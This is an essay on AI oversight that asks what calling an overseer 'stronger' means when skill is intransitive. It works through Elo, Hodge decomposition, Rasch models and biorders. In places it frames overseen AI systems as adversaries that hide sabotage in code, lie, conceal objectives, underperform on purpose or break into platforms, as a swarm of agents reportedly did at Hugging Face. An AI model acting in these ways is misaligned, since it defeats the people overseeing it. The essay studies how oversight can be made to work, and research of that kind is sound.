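# Intransitive Skill in Adversarial Games and the Idea of a Stronger Overseer

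## What it means to call an overseer stronger

Overseeing an AI system means checking its answers, code or logs, deciding whether to accept them, and often training the system on those decisions. The overseer, which checks the overseen system, can be a person, another AI system or a team of both. Researchers who propose oversight schemes nearly always compare the capabilities of the two. Some want a more capable overseer, while others expect a less capable one and look for ways to make oversight work despite that.

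Many contests have no single ranking of players from weakest to strongest, though people who call an overseer "stronger" talk as if there were one. Player A may usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A, as in rock, paper, scissors. Mathematicians call such a relation intransitive, and where it holds, "the stronger player" means little unless the opponent is specified.

The evaluation organisation METR recently investigated a swarm of AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a message board with some 1.2 million file fragments. METR's small team used AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). The team was still unsure whether its AI was describing the agents' behaviour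 accurately. A high benchmark score for that AI would not have settled the question, because the team needed to know whether it would catch what these particular agents had done from reading these transcripts.

### Claims about relative strength

This field is usually called scalable oversight, and its definition did not always involve relative strength. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term to mean making effective use of limited human oversight in training, so the constraint was human time. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were writing about systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and notes that there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

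Bowman's wording tied the comparison to a set of skills and a task, but later statements keep only "weaker" and "stronger". Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe protocols that "enable a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger system", and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the question as "how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system".

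Iterated amplification is the best-known scheme that relies on a more capable overseer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. A human expert H trains an agent X. To answer a question, H splits it into subquestions, hands each to a copy of X, and combines the replies. X then learns to predict the team's answers, and the team is written Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X). At the start, X answers at random and the team is no better than H alone. As X improves, so does the team, which gives X better answers to learn from. Christiano and colleagues describe the team as "modestly smarter than X working on its own" throughout training. They openly assume that several agents working together can solve problems more effectively than one.

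In that scheme, the team mostly supplies training answers. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the team also acts as overseer. A human with access to the model M checks M itself whenever M changes.

In the original experiments, being "smarter" meant getting more questions right, and neither the team nor the agent was trying to deceive the other. The experiments covered five toy algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. Amplification learned all five, at worst modestly more slowly than ordinary training on the true answers. In the interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

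Weak-to-strong schemes start from the opposite assumption. A superhuman assistant might write a million lines of complicated code, and no person could say reliably whether the code was safe to run. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore ask "how can a weak supervisor oversee a model much smarter than it?" They study the question with a small model in the human's place. They train the small model on true answers, let it label fresh examples, and train a large model on those imperfect labels. A second copy of the large model, trained on true answers, sets the ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that weak supervision recovers:

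$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student recovers half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. GPT-4 recovered about half on language tasks under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much earlier model. Adding a training term that rewards confident predictions raised the figure to nearly 80%, though results were considerably worse on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real alignment training.

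The meaning of "weak" and "strong" is clear in this experiment because the models come from one family, spread over seven orders of magnitude of training compute, and the large model scores better on each task. But the errors in the supervisor's labels are unintentional, and the student does not choose its behaviour to exploit them. The experiment therefore tests learning from a weaker teacher, which is quite different from catching a stronger adversary.

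The same model can also be a poor overseer in one role and a decent one in another. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) studies the case where the final task is too hard for the supervisor to solve or even judge, and finds that a weak model is more useful when it writes critiques than when it gives labels or verdicts.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies nested oversight, a chain of such steps in which a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Each step involves a new pair of agents and needs its own claim about their relative strength.

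### Games, win matrices and ratings

A simple model from game theory can make these claims exact. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Oversight resembles such a game when the overseen system tries to get something forbidden past the overseer, and Engels and colleagues model it this way. The resemblance is poor when the system is honest and shares the overseer's goal of finding its mistakes, but the hostile case is the relevant one for judging an overseer's strength.

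Leaving draws aside, a pairing of two players comes down to one number, the probability $p_{ij}$ that player $i$ beats player $j$. A table of these numbers for every pair is a win matrix. It is often handier to work with log-odds, the logarithm of the win probability divided by the loss probability:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$$

An even match has log-odds of zero. A side that wins ten times for every loss has log-odds of about 2.3, using natural logarithms, and its opponent has about −2.3.

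A win matrix for a hundred players has 4,950 separate pairings to measure, so people who run chess and Go tournaments compress it. The Elo system, named after Arpad Elo, gives each player a single rating $r$ and predicts

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A player with a 100-point lead is predicted to win 64% of games, rising to 76% with a 200-point lead and about 91% with a 400-point lead. The log-odds of winning are linear in the rating difference, so every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

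After each match, the rating system subtracts the player's predicted probability of winning from the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), multiplies the difference by a constant, usually 16 or 32, and adds the result to the player's rating. With a constant of 32, a favourite who leads by 400 points gains about 3 points for winning and loses about 29 for losing.

Ratings are attractive because they can be used to predict results between players who have never met. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 above C, the formula gives A a 91% chance against C. Anyone who wants to know how an overseer will do against next year's system would like this kind of prediction.

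Rating players with a single number assumes that skill is transitive. In *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?*, Poddiakov quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition of a transitive relation: "whenever x dominates y and y dominates z, then also x dominates z". Ratings always meet this definition, because if A's rating is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's. As Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) write in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, the Elo system therefore "bakes-in the assumption that relative skill is transitive".

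Suppose three players enter a tournament, and each always makes the same choice in rock, paper, scissors. Their win matrix is:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | – | 0 | 1 |
| **paper** | 1 | – | 0 |
| **scissors** | 0 | 1 | – |

If one player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, no three ratings can put each player above the one it beats. The Elo system gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every match, although every result is certain. More games do not correct this, because Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings stop changing once each player's predicted wins add up to their actual total. Each player here wins one of two games, and two predictions of 50% also add up to one win, so the ratings stay equal even though every match prediction is wrong.

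Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in a real game, among programs that play Go. They looked at the program Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a network that estimates who is winning (the value version) and one using a network that proposes moves (the policy version).

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% |
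| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% |

The policy version won every game against Zen, and Zen usually beat the value version. But the policy version lost 70% of its games against the value version, although a single ranking based on the other two results would have made it the favourite. The ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

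Cycles do not even require strategy. Poddiakov discusses four dice that the statistician Bradley Efron designed, with these faces:

- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- B: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- C: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- D: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

Four dice can be numbered so that A rolls higher than B two times in three, and so do B against C, C against D, and D against A. One teacher had students bet on such dice and watched them look for the best one, which does not exist. An overseer's performance also varies from case to case, so even when each result is a single number, one overseer can do better than a second more often than not, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first.

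If each of Efron's four dice plays the other three equally often, C has the best overall record, winning about 52% of its games, and A has the worst, winning about 48%. A rating system would therefore rank C first, even though B beats C two times in three. A reader might suspect a problem if the ratings were equal, but this ranking has a clear leader and still misleads anyone who has to choose a die to roll against C.

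### Three readings of "stronger"

"The overseer is stronger than the system" can mean that this overseer, with its particular instructions, tools and time, beats this system at this game more often than not. This claim concerns one entry in the win matrix, so cycles elsewhere in the matrix do not affect it, and playing enough matches will estimate the win rate to any desired precision. The claim applies only to these exact players, since a language model with a new prompt or an extra tool may play quite differently. Winning more than half the time is also a low bar for safety, so stating the win rate is more useful than calling the overseer "stronger".

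People may also mean that the overseer ranks higher on a general scale, such as a rating, a benchmark average or the amount of training compute. Such a claim is easy to check and often informative, but it describes an average, and a particular match-up may be very different. Arbital's *Informed oversight* considers an overseer that is smarter than the agent it judges. Judging efficiently can still be difficult, because the weaker agent may think thoughts that the overseer does not. Suppose the weaker agent solves a whole Sudoku and submits only part of it. The overseer has to find out whether that part can be completed, which the weaker agent already knows.

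An overseer that is weaker in general can have the same kind of advantage. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people assisted by a language model had done well, and concluded that the people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes to build such an advantage deliberately, by training an overseer on a large body of experiments on one particular model. The overseer would then answer questions such as whether that model hides an objective or underperforms on purpose. It might be excellent at checking that model even if it were unremarkable by general measures of ability.

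Finally, "stronger" can mean harder for any opponent to beat. A player is then judged by its worst result against any opponent, and game theorists measure its weakness in this respect as its exploitability. Suppose a fourth player joins the tournament and chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal chances. Counting a draw as half a win, this player scores 50% on average against everyone. It does not beat rock, and its rating is no higher than rock's. But it is much stronger than rock for someone guarding against an unknown adversary, because paper beats rock every time and no opponent can average more than 50% against the random player.

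If skill were transitive, one could infer the other readings from the match-up fairly safely. An overseer that beat the strongest known system would also beat everything that system beats, and a decent scale would rank the overseer highest. People who design oversight schemes routinely rely on this kind of inference, because the opponent keeps changing and they cannot test an overseer against a system that does not exist yet. In amplification, X is different after every round of training, and in nested oversight, both players are new at every link.

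When skill is cyclic, an overseer can beat one system and still lose to another that the first system beats, just as rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper. The opponent that defeats an overseer therefore need not be stronger than the systems the overseer has already beaten, and a tester who tries only the highest-rated opponents may never find it.

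## Theory: when a single rating can describe skill

A single rating per player reproduces some tables of results perfectly but is useless for rock, paper, scissors. Most real contests fall between these extremes. An exact condition determines whether ratings can reproduce a table, and there is a standard way to measure how far a table is from meeting it.

Let $a_{ij}$ be the log-odds that player $i$ beats player $j$, so that $a_{ji}=-a_{ij}$. The Elo formula is then $a_{ij}=r_i-r_j$, with ratings measured in units of log-odds (one unit is about 174 Elo points). A table of log-odds is additive if some set of ratings satisfies this equation for every pair. In an additive table, A's log-odds against C equal A's log-odds against B plus B's log-odds against C.

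### A test on three players at a time

Balduzzi and colleagues state the condition as a test on triples. Ratings can reproduce a table exactly if and only if, for every three players $i$, $j$ and $k$,

$$a_{ij}+a_{jk}+a_{ki}=0$$

If ratings exist, the sum is $(r_i-r_j)+(r_j-r_k)+(r_k-r_i)$, which is zero. Conversely, if every triple sums to zero, we can pick any player as player 1, rate it zero, and give every other player $i$ the rating $a_{i1}$. Because the sum for $i$, $j$ and player 1 is zero, $a_{ij}=a_{i1}-a_{j1}$, which is $r_i-r_j$. This argument uses only the triples that include player 1, so it is enough to check those.

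The test is easiest to apply by multiplying odds instead of adding log-odds. Suppose A beats B two games to one, B beats C three games to one, and A beats C six games to one. This triple passes because 2 × 3 = 6. In log-odds, 0.69 + 1.10 − 1.79 = 0, and Elo ratings of 311 for A, 191 for B and 0 for C give the correct odds for every pairing.

No three ratings can reproduce the results of the first three of Efron's dice. Die A beats B two to one, and B beats C two to one, so ratings that fit those odds would have A beating C four to one. In fact, C beats A five to four. The log-odds around the triple sum to 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.22, or about 1.61, whereas any three ratings would make them sum to zero.

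### Splitting a table into scores and cycles

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, brought a tool from geometry to this problem. The Hodge decomposition splits any table of log-odds, in exactly one way, into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part that no scores can reproduce. When every pair has played, each player's score is its average log-odds against the whole field of $n$ players, counting zero against itself:

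$$r_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}a_{ij}\qquad\qquad a_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+c_{ij}$$

The leftover $c_{ij}$ is the cyclic part. It averages to zero for each player, so it makes nobody better or worse overall. For the three dice, the scores are 0.157 for A, zero for B and −0.157 for C, and the split is:

| Pairing | Log-odds | Part from scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.693 | 0.157 | 0.536 |
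| B against C | 0.693 | 0.157 | 0.536 |
| C against A | 0.223 | −0.313 | 0.536 |

With three players, the cyclic part is the same for each pair around the cycle and equals a third of the sum in the triple test. Here it is larger than any difference between the scores. Based on the scores alone, A should beat C in 58% of rolls, but it wins only 44%.

Larger tables leave much more room for cycles. A hundred players have 4,950 pairings, but their scores account for only 99 independent numbers, which leaves 4,851 for the cyclic part. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed multidimensional Elo, which gives each player extra numbers to capture some of the cyclic part.

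Jiang and colleagues call the size of the leftover a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A small leftover means the scores explain most of the results, and a large one means the data have no reasonable overall ranking. It also matters which comparisons the leftover comes from. In their example, a group of gourmets has combined preferences that form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer the second group of foods to the first. A ranking of the six foods would correctly put the second group above the first, but the order within each group would be meaningless. A ranking of overseers could likewise be meaningful only where the gaps are large.

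Elo, however, matches total wins rather than averaging log-odds. The two methods agree on additive tables but can disagree on others. In *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) warn that with win-loss data, even a complete and balanced set of matches does not guarantee that the fitted ratings recover the score part of the table.

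### Players in perfect order whom ratings still misplace

A table can fail the triple test without containing any cycle. In Okahara and colleagues' account, transitivity comes in several strengths, each of which implies the weaker ones. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The conditions then differ in what they require of A against C:

| Condition | Chance that A beats C |
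|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | at least 50% |
| Moderate transitivity | at least 60% |
| Strong transitivity | at least 70% |
| Additivity | 78% exactly |

People usually mean weak transitivity when they say that skill is transitive, and ranking players from best to worst requires nothing more. Elo makes the much stronger assumption of additivity, under which A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C determine A's exact win rate against C.

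The gap between the two can put players in the wrong order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of three-player games in which player 1 beats both of the others narrowly, while player 2 loses narrowly to player 1 and crushes player 3. With narrow wins at 55% and the crushing one at 95%, the table is:

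| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| **Player 2** | 45% | – | 95% | 70% |
| **Player 3** | 45% | 5% | – | 25% |

The players have a clear order, since player 1 beats everyone and player 2 beats player 3. But if all pairs play equally often, Elo rates player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and predicts that player 2 will win 61% of their games, while the actual figure is 45%.

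*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves that if every player is equally likely to meet every other, then with unlimited data Elo ranks players by their average win rate. Suppose there are three players, and player 1 beats each of the others with probability $\gamma>1/2$, while player 2 beats player 3 with probability $\delta$. Elo rates player 2 above player 1 whenever $\delta>3\gamma-1$, even though player 1 is favored against both opponents. At $\gamma=0.55$, this happens for any $\delta$ above 65%. The error is impossible once player 1 wins at least two-thirds of its games. It is also impossible under strong transitivity, where the order of average win rates is always the true order.

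*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives a borderline case from an imaginary pentathlon. One agent beats both of its rivals in most events, but Elo gives it the same rating as an agent that beats only one rival.

If the two players were candidate overseers, player 1 would have a slight edge over every system it might face, while player 2 would do very well against weak systems but lose more often than not to the strongest one. Someone worried about the worst case would want player 1, even though player 2 has the higher rating.

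### Measuring how intransitive a table is

The simplest measure counts the triples that form a cycle. It is directly relevant to whether an order exists, but it ignores the size of the wins, so three 51% wins in a circle count as much as three 99% wins. Okahara and colleagues add that the count does not necessarily rise as a table moves further from a transitive one.

The Hodge decomposition gives a measure that does depend on size. The sum of squares of the original log-odds splits exactly between its two parts, so we can calculate the cyclic share. This share is 85% for the three dice and 33% for the 55% and 95% example above, even though that table has a perfect order. The name "cyclic part" is therefore a little misleading, because the part includes every departure from additivity, even those that reverse no result.

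Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, compare the two parts directly:

$$I=\frac{1+\lVert\text{cyclic part}\rVert}{1+\lVert\text{part from scores}\rVert}$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and adding one avoids division by zero. Hamilton and colleagues call a table effectively intransitive when $I$ is above 1. The dice score about 1.5 and the Bertrand example about 0.8, so this threshold classifies both sensibly.

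The measure was also tested on simulated players of rock, paper, scissors. When the players mixed only rock and scissors, $I$ never rose above 1. When each player favoured a different one of the three moves, $I$ was above 1 and grew without limit as the players became more predictable. This growth is a success but also a weakness, because a player that always wins has infinite log-odds, and if an analyst caps them, the choice of cap partly determines the result. The measure also needs results for every pair of players. In the simulations, it took more than a thousand games per pair to stabilise, though far fewer gave a rough indication.

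### Why the match schedule changes the ratings

If a table is additive and the matches connect all the players, the ratings come out the same no matter who plays whom, apart from chance. Hamilton and colleagues prove that for any table that is not additive, at least two match schedules lead to different final ratings. Ratings are final when the next game is not expected to move anyone's rating up or down.

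For example, suppose an organiser runs only two of the three possible pairings of the dice, any number of times. The table below sets C's rating to zero.

| Pairs that play | A | B | C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 241 | 120 | 0 | A, B, C |
| B–C and A–C | −39 | 120 | 0 | B, C, A |

In the first schedule, A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, so each is rated 120 points above the die it beats, and A is 241 points above C after rounding. In the second, A plays only C and loses five to four, so A finishes last and B first. In the third, A plays both B and C, which don't play each other, and C finishes first. The organiser can therefore make any of the three dice the winner by choosing the schedule, without changing the dice.

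The general proof works the same way. If the matches form a tree, meaning exactly one chain of opponents connects any two players, the difference between two players' ratings is the sum of the log-odds along their chain. A table that fails the triple test has two chains between the same players with different sums, and the organiser can choose a schedule that contains either one. Schedules that mix the two give rating differences in between.

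Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when their skill is strongly transitive. Tang and colleagues construct five players in a strongly transitive order and a schedule of four pairings. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but the schedule never pairs them. Player 3 plays the weakest player and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 would do just as well against the weakest player, but it plays the top player, to whom it almost always loses, and player 4, whom it beats 70% of the time. With infinite data, player 3 ends up about 640 Elo points above player 2. Tang and colleagues also simulated 10,000 games and put confidence intervals around the ratings. Some players were still ranked in the wrong order with clearly separate intervals, because the intervals account for luck in the games but not for the error caused by the schedule.

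Real schedules are far from even. Tang and colleagues found that players tend to meet opponents of similar strength. The correlation between the two players' ratings was 0.40 in online chess and 0.57 in Scrabble. AI developers also choose their pairings, and they have good reason to test a new overseer mostly against the newest systems. If the underlying table is not additive, the overseer's rating depends partly on that choice.

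### Duplicate players

Adding a copy of a player changes the ratings for much the same reason, because it gives everyone extra games against that player. Balduzzi and colleagues start with a pure cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, or log-odds of 4.6. Every player has one big win and one big loss, so all three averages are zero. They then add a second copy of C:

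| | A | B | first C | second C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 |
| **B** | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| **first C** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **second C** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A now loses to two opponents, and B beats two. B's average log-odds are therefore much higher than A's, though A still wins 99% of their games. Elo ratings shift less but in the same direction, putting B about 180 points above A if every pair plays equally often. Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that copies would not affect the ratings.

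This can happen without a cycle. Lanctot and colleagues give an example with three players in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With one copy of each player and equal numbers of games, Elo gives A about a 78% chance against C. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because the many games against B pull the fit towards the two narrow results, which alone would imply only 57%. A group of overseers or systems under test may well contain near-copies, such as several versions of one model with slightly different training, and each extra version adds weight to the same match-up.

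Removing a player can be just as disruptive. Among Efron's four dice, C ranks first and A last. Removing D reverses that order, giving A the highest win rate, at 56%, and C the lowest, at 44%.

### What would be evidence of an order

Elo software will produce ratings in all of these cases. Hamilton and colleagues prove that for any set of win probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and any schedule that connects the players, there is exactly one set of final ratings, even if the players have no consistent order. So overseers' ratings, even stable ones based on a great many games, are not evidence that one overseer is stronger than another in general.

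More data alone will not help. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, work out how many games are enough for an accurate Elo fit. For ten players, about 38,000 games per pair guarantee, with 95% confidence, that each player's total of predicted wins is within 0.1 of what perfect data would give. The guarantee covers only these totals, so predictions for individual match-ups can still be badly wrong.

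Better evidence comes from the residuals, the differences between the actual results and what the ratings predict for each pair. But small residuals support the ratings only if the schedule of matches could have produced large ones. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that if the matches form a tree, the residuals are always zero and no test can detect a misfit. This is why the ratings fit both schedules in the dice example perfectly. If researchers measure only the links in nested oversight, those links form a chain, which is also a tree, so ratings would fit perfectly even if a single rating could not describe skill.

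Ratings can misfit the results only where the matches form a loop. The number of independent loops is the number of pairs that have played, minus the number of players, plus one. A report on ratings should give that number along with the residuals.

The test also needs enough games for each loop. If three players form a mild cycle, each beating the next 55% of the time, the true sum in the triple test is 0.60. With a hundred games per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.35, so the test would often miss the cycle. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level takes roughly 260 games per pair. Finding no cycle after only twenty games is therefore very weak evidence that the players can be ranked in a consistent order.

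With enough data, departures from additivity seem to be common. Singh and Davidov found persistent cyclic structure among American professional basketball teams. Tang and colleagues tested eight collections of results, including chess, Go, tennis and people's votes between chatbots. They fitted extra parameters on half of the games and used them to predict the other half. If one fixed rating per player explained everything, the extra parameters should not have improved the predictions, but they did in all eight collections, by more than chance could plausibly explain.

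Even so, Elo or a close relative with one main score per player best predicted the next game in seven of the eight collections. Richer models have more numbers to estimate, and Tang and colleagues found that they typically needed about a thousand games per player before they predicted better. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, which had only 27 types of deck and thousands of games for each. When data are scarce, a single rating can predict best even though its assumption that skill is additive is false, so its success there is not good evidence for that assumption.

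A more demanding check is to hide all the games between certain pairs, fit ratings to the rest, and predict the hidden results. People want to use overseer ratings in a similar way, to predict match-ups that nobody has tested. Another way to check the same assumption is to refit the ratings with different schedules or after dropping near-copies. If the table is additive, the ratings should barely change.

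A table can fail all of these checks and still be weakly transitive, so none of them quite settles whether an order exists. Settling that requires looking at who beats whom in each pair and how certain each result is. Okahara and colleagues' model does this by estimating the probability that a table satisfies weak, moderate or strong transitivity. A high probability of weak transitivity alone would justify saying which of two overseers ranks higher, but not by how much or how either would do against a system outside the table.

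## Theory: games in which overseer and overseen have different roles

In chess, any player can meet any other, so a win matrix has the same names down the side and along the top. Overseers do not play other overseers. They check systems, and the results fill a two-role table with overseers as rows and overseen systems as columns. Each entry is the probability that a particular overseer catches a particular system. Two of each are enough to show how such a table can defeat a rating:

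| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer 1** | 90% | 20% |
| **Overseer 2** | 20% | 90% |

System 1 might hide sabotage in code, which overseer 1 reads well, while system 2 might lie in conversation, which overseer 2 is better at noticing than overseer 1.

A three-way cycle cannot appear in a two-role table, because it needs three players who all meet. Any three players from two groups include two from the same group, and those two never meet. The triple test therefore cannot be applied. The shortest loop passes through four players, from overseer 1 to system 1, then to overseer 2, system 2 and back. In such a loop, the overseers specialise, each doing well against a system that usually gets past the other.

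### Scores for both sides

The counterpart of Elo gives each overseer a score $o_i$ and each system a score $s_j$. The log-odds $a_{ij}$ that overseer $i$ catches system $j$ are then

$$a_{ij}=o_i-s_j$$

This is the Rasch model from test theory. *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (Rasch, 1961) applies it to people answering intelligence test questions, where $o_i$ is a person's ability and $s_j$ is a question's difficulty.

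Scores can reproduce a table exactly if and only if every block of two overseers and two systems satisfies

$$a_{11}+a_{22}=a_{12}+a_{21}$$

If scores exist, both sides equal $o_1+o_2-s_1-s_2$. For the converse, let overseer $i$ have the score $o_i=a_{i1}$ and system $j$ the score $s_j=a_{11}-a_{1j}$. Applying the equation to rows 1 and $i$ and columns 1 and $j$ gives $a_{ij}=a_{i1}+a_{1j}-a_{11}=o_i-s_j$. Only blocks containing the first row and first column need checking, so ten overseers and ten systems require 81 checks.

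Rearranging the equation gives $a_{11}-a_{21}=a_{12}-a_{22}$, so overseer 1's lead over overseer 2, measured in log-odds, must be the same against both systems. In the example, overseer 1 leads overseer 2 by 3.58 against system 1 and trails it by 3.58 against system 2.

Elo-style fitting depends only on each player's total wins and losses. On average, each overseer wins 1.1 of its two matches and each system loses 1.1 of its two. The only scores that match these totals are equal for the two overseers and equal for the two systems. The predicted chance of a catch is then 55% in all four match-ups, which is wrong by 35 percentage points in each.

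Scores can be even more misleading when the table is only partly filled. If nobody has tried overseer 2 on system 2, the other three results form a tree, so scores fit them perfectly. The predicted odds of a catch in the missing match-up are then ¼ × ¼ ÷ 9, or 1 to 144, which is a probability of 0.7%, while the true probability is 90%.

Rasch required of measurement that "a comparison between two individuals should be independent of which particular stimuli" the tester used. Here the stimuli are the systems, and the comparison between overseers depends on them. Overseer 1 comes out about 620 Elo points ahead when tested only on system 1, and 620 points behind when tested only on system 2.

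Some real data meet the requirement. Using a related model of mistakes in reading aloud, Rasch grouped children by their total mistakes and found that the relative difficulty of the texts was the same for good and poor readers. That check would not detect the problem here, because the two overseers have the same total and would be in the same group.

Overseers can still compete indirectly if they judge the same cases and we count only those that exactly one of them gets right. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes a link between the Rasch model and the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind Elo. Under the Rasch model, overseer 1's share of these cases depends on the two overseers' scores and not on which system produced the cases. In the example, however, if the overseers' errors are independent, overseer 1 wins 36 of every 37 such cases from system 1 and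 loses 36 of every 37 from system 2, so the choice of cases determines which overseer wins.

Balduzzi and colleagues deal with the missing matches differently, in tables of AI agents and the tasks they attempt. They fill in each comparison between two agents with the difference between their average scores, and do the same for tasks. The triple test then works again, and it passes exactly when an agent's average skill minus a task's average difficulty explains every result. The filled-in table can contain what looks like a three-way cycle, such as overseer 1 above overseer 2, overseer 2 above a system, and that system above overseer 1. But the two overseers never played each other, so the comparison between them comes only from averages over other matches.

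### Ordering overseers without exact scores

Here too, additivity requires more than an order. To test for order alone, we can choose a cut-off, say 50%, and replace each percentage in the table with a yes or no for whether the overseer catches the system at least that often. The social scientist Louis Guttman studied scales of this kind in the 1940s, with people in place of overseers and problems in place of systems.

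Such a table has a consistent order if no two overseers each catch a system that the other misses. Bouyssou and Doignon (2019), in *Chain Representations of Nested Families of Biorders*, call a table that meets this condition a biorder. An older name is a Ferrers relation. In a biorder, the sets of systems that the overseers catch are nested, so that of any two overseers, one catches everything the other does. Sorting the rows and columns then gives the table a staircase shape:

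| | System P (0) | System Q (1) | System R (2) | System S (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overseer A (3)** | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **Overseer B (2)** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Overseer C (1)** | yes | no | no | no |

The numbers in brackets are scores, and an overseer catches a system exactly when its own score is higher. Falmagne and Ducamp (1969), in *Composite measurement*, proved that scores like these exist for every finite biorder, and only for biorders. An overseer's score can be the number of systems it catches, and a system's score can be the highest score among the overseers that miss it, or zero if none do. This works because if one overseer catches a system and another misses it, the first also catches everything the second catches, so the first has a higher score.

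The two-overseer example is the smallest table that is not a biorder, and every other such table contains a block like it. Several scores per player can still describe these tables. *A Note on Covering Young Diagrams with Applications to Local Dimension* (2019) defines the Ferrers dimension of a table as the smallest number of staircase tables whose overlap reproduces it. The example has dimension two. The two scales could be code and conversation, with an overseer catching a system only if it outscores the system on both. Overseer 1 then fails against system 2 on conversation, and overseer 2 fails against system 1 on code.

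The cut-off can decide which overseer comes out ahead:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer A** | 60% | 60% |
| **Overseer B** | 90% | 30% |

At a cut-off of 50%, A catches both systems and B catches only one. At 80%, B catches one system and A catches neither. Both yes-or-no tables are biorders, but they rank A and B in opposite orders. Bouyssou and Doignon prove that a series of nested biorders, which successive cut-offs can produce, always has a set of scores, but the scores may differ between cut-offs. Someone who needs an overseer to be 99% reliable should therefore not rely on a ranking made at 50%.

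One overseer ranks above another at every cut-off only if it does at least as well against each system. Its average is then also at least as high for any mix of the tested systems. Additive tables always allow such a ranking, but so do many others. For example, an overseer that catches two systems 99% and 60% of the time is clearly better than one that catches them 90% and 55% of the time, although the odds fail the two-by-two test badly. A new system could still reverse the order.

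When two overseers cannot be ranked, a lab may have good reason to keep both. If it rejected any work that either overseer flagged, it would catch each system in the running example 92% of the time, assuming independent errors, without having to know which system it faced. It would also raise more false alarms. If the lab had looked only at the tied ratings, it might have dropped one overseer as redundant.

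### Overseers that suit particular systems

Language models seem to judge some systems differently for reasons specific to the pairing of judge and system. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether answers from 39 models were correct. They measured each judge's similarity to each model by how much their answers overlapped on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, beyond the overlap expected by chance given their accuracy.

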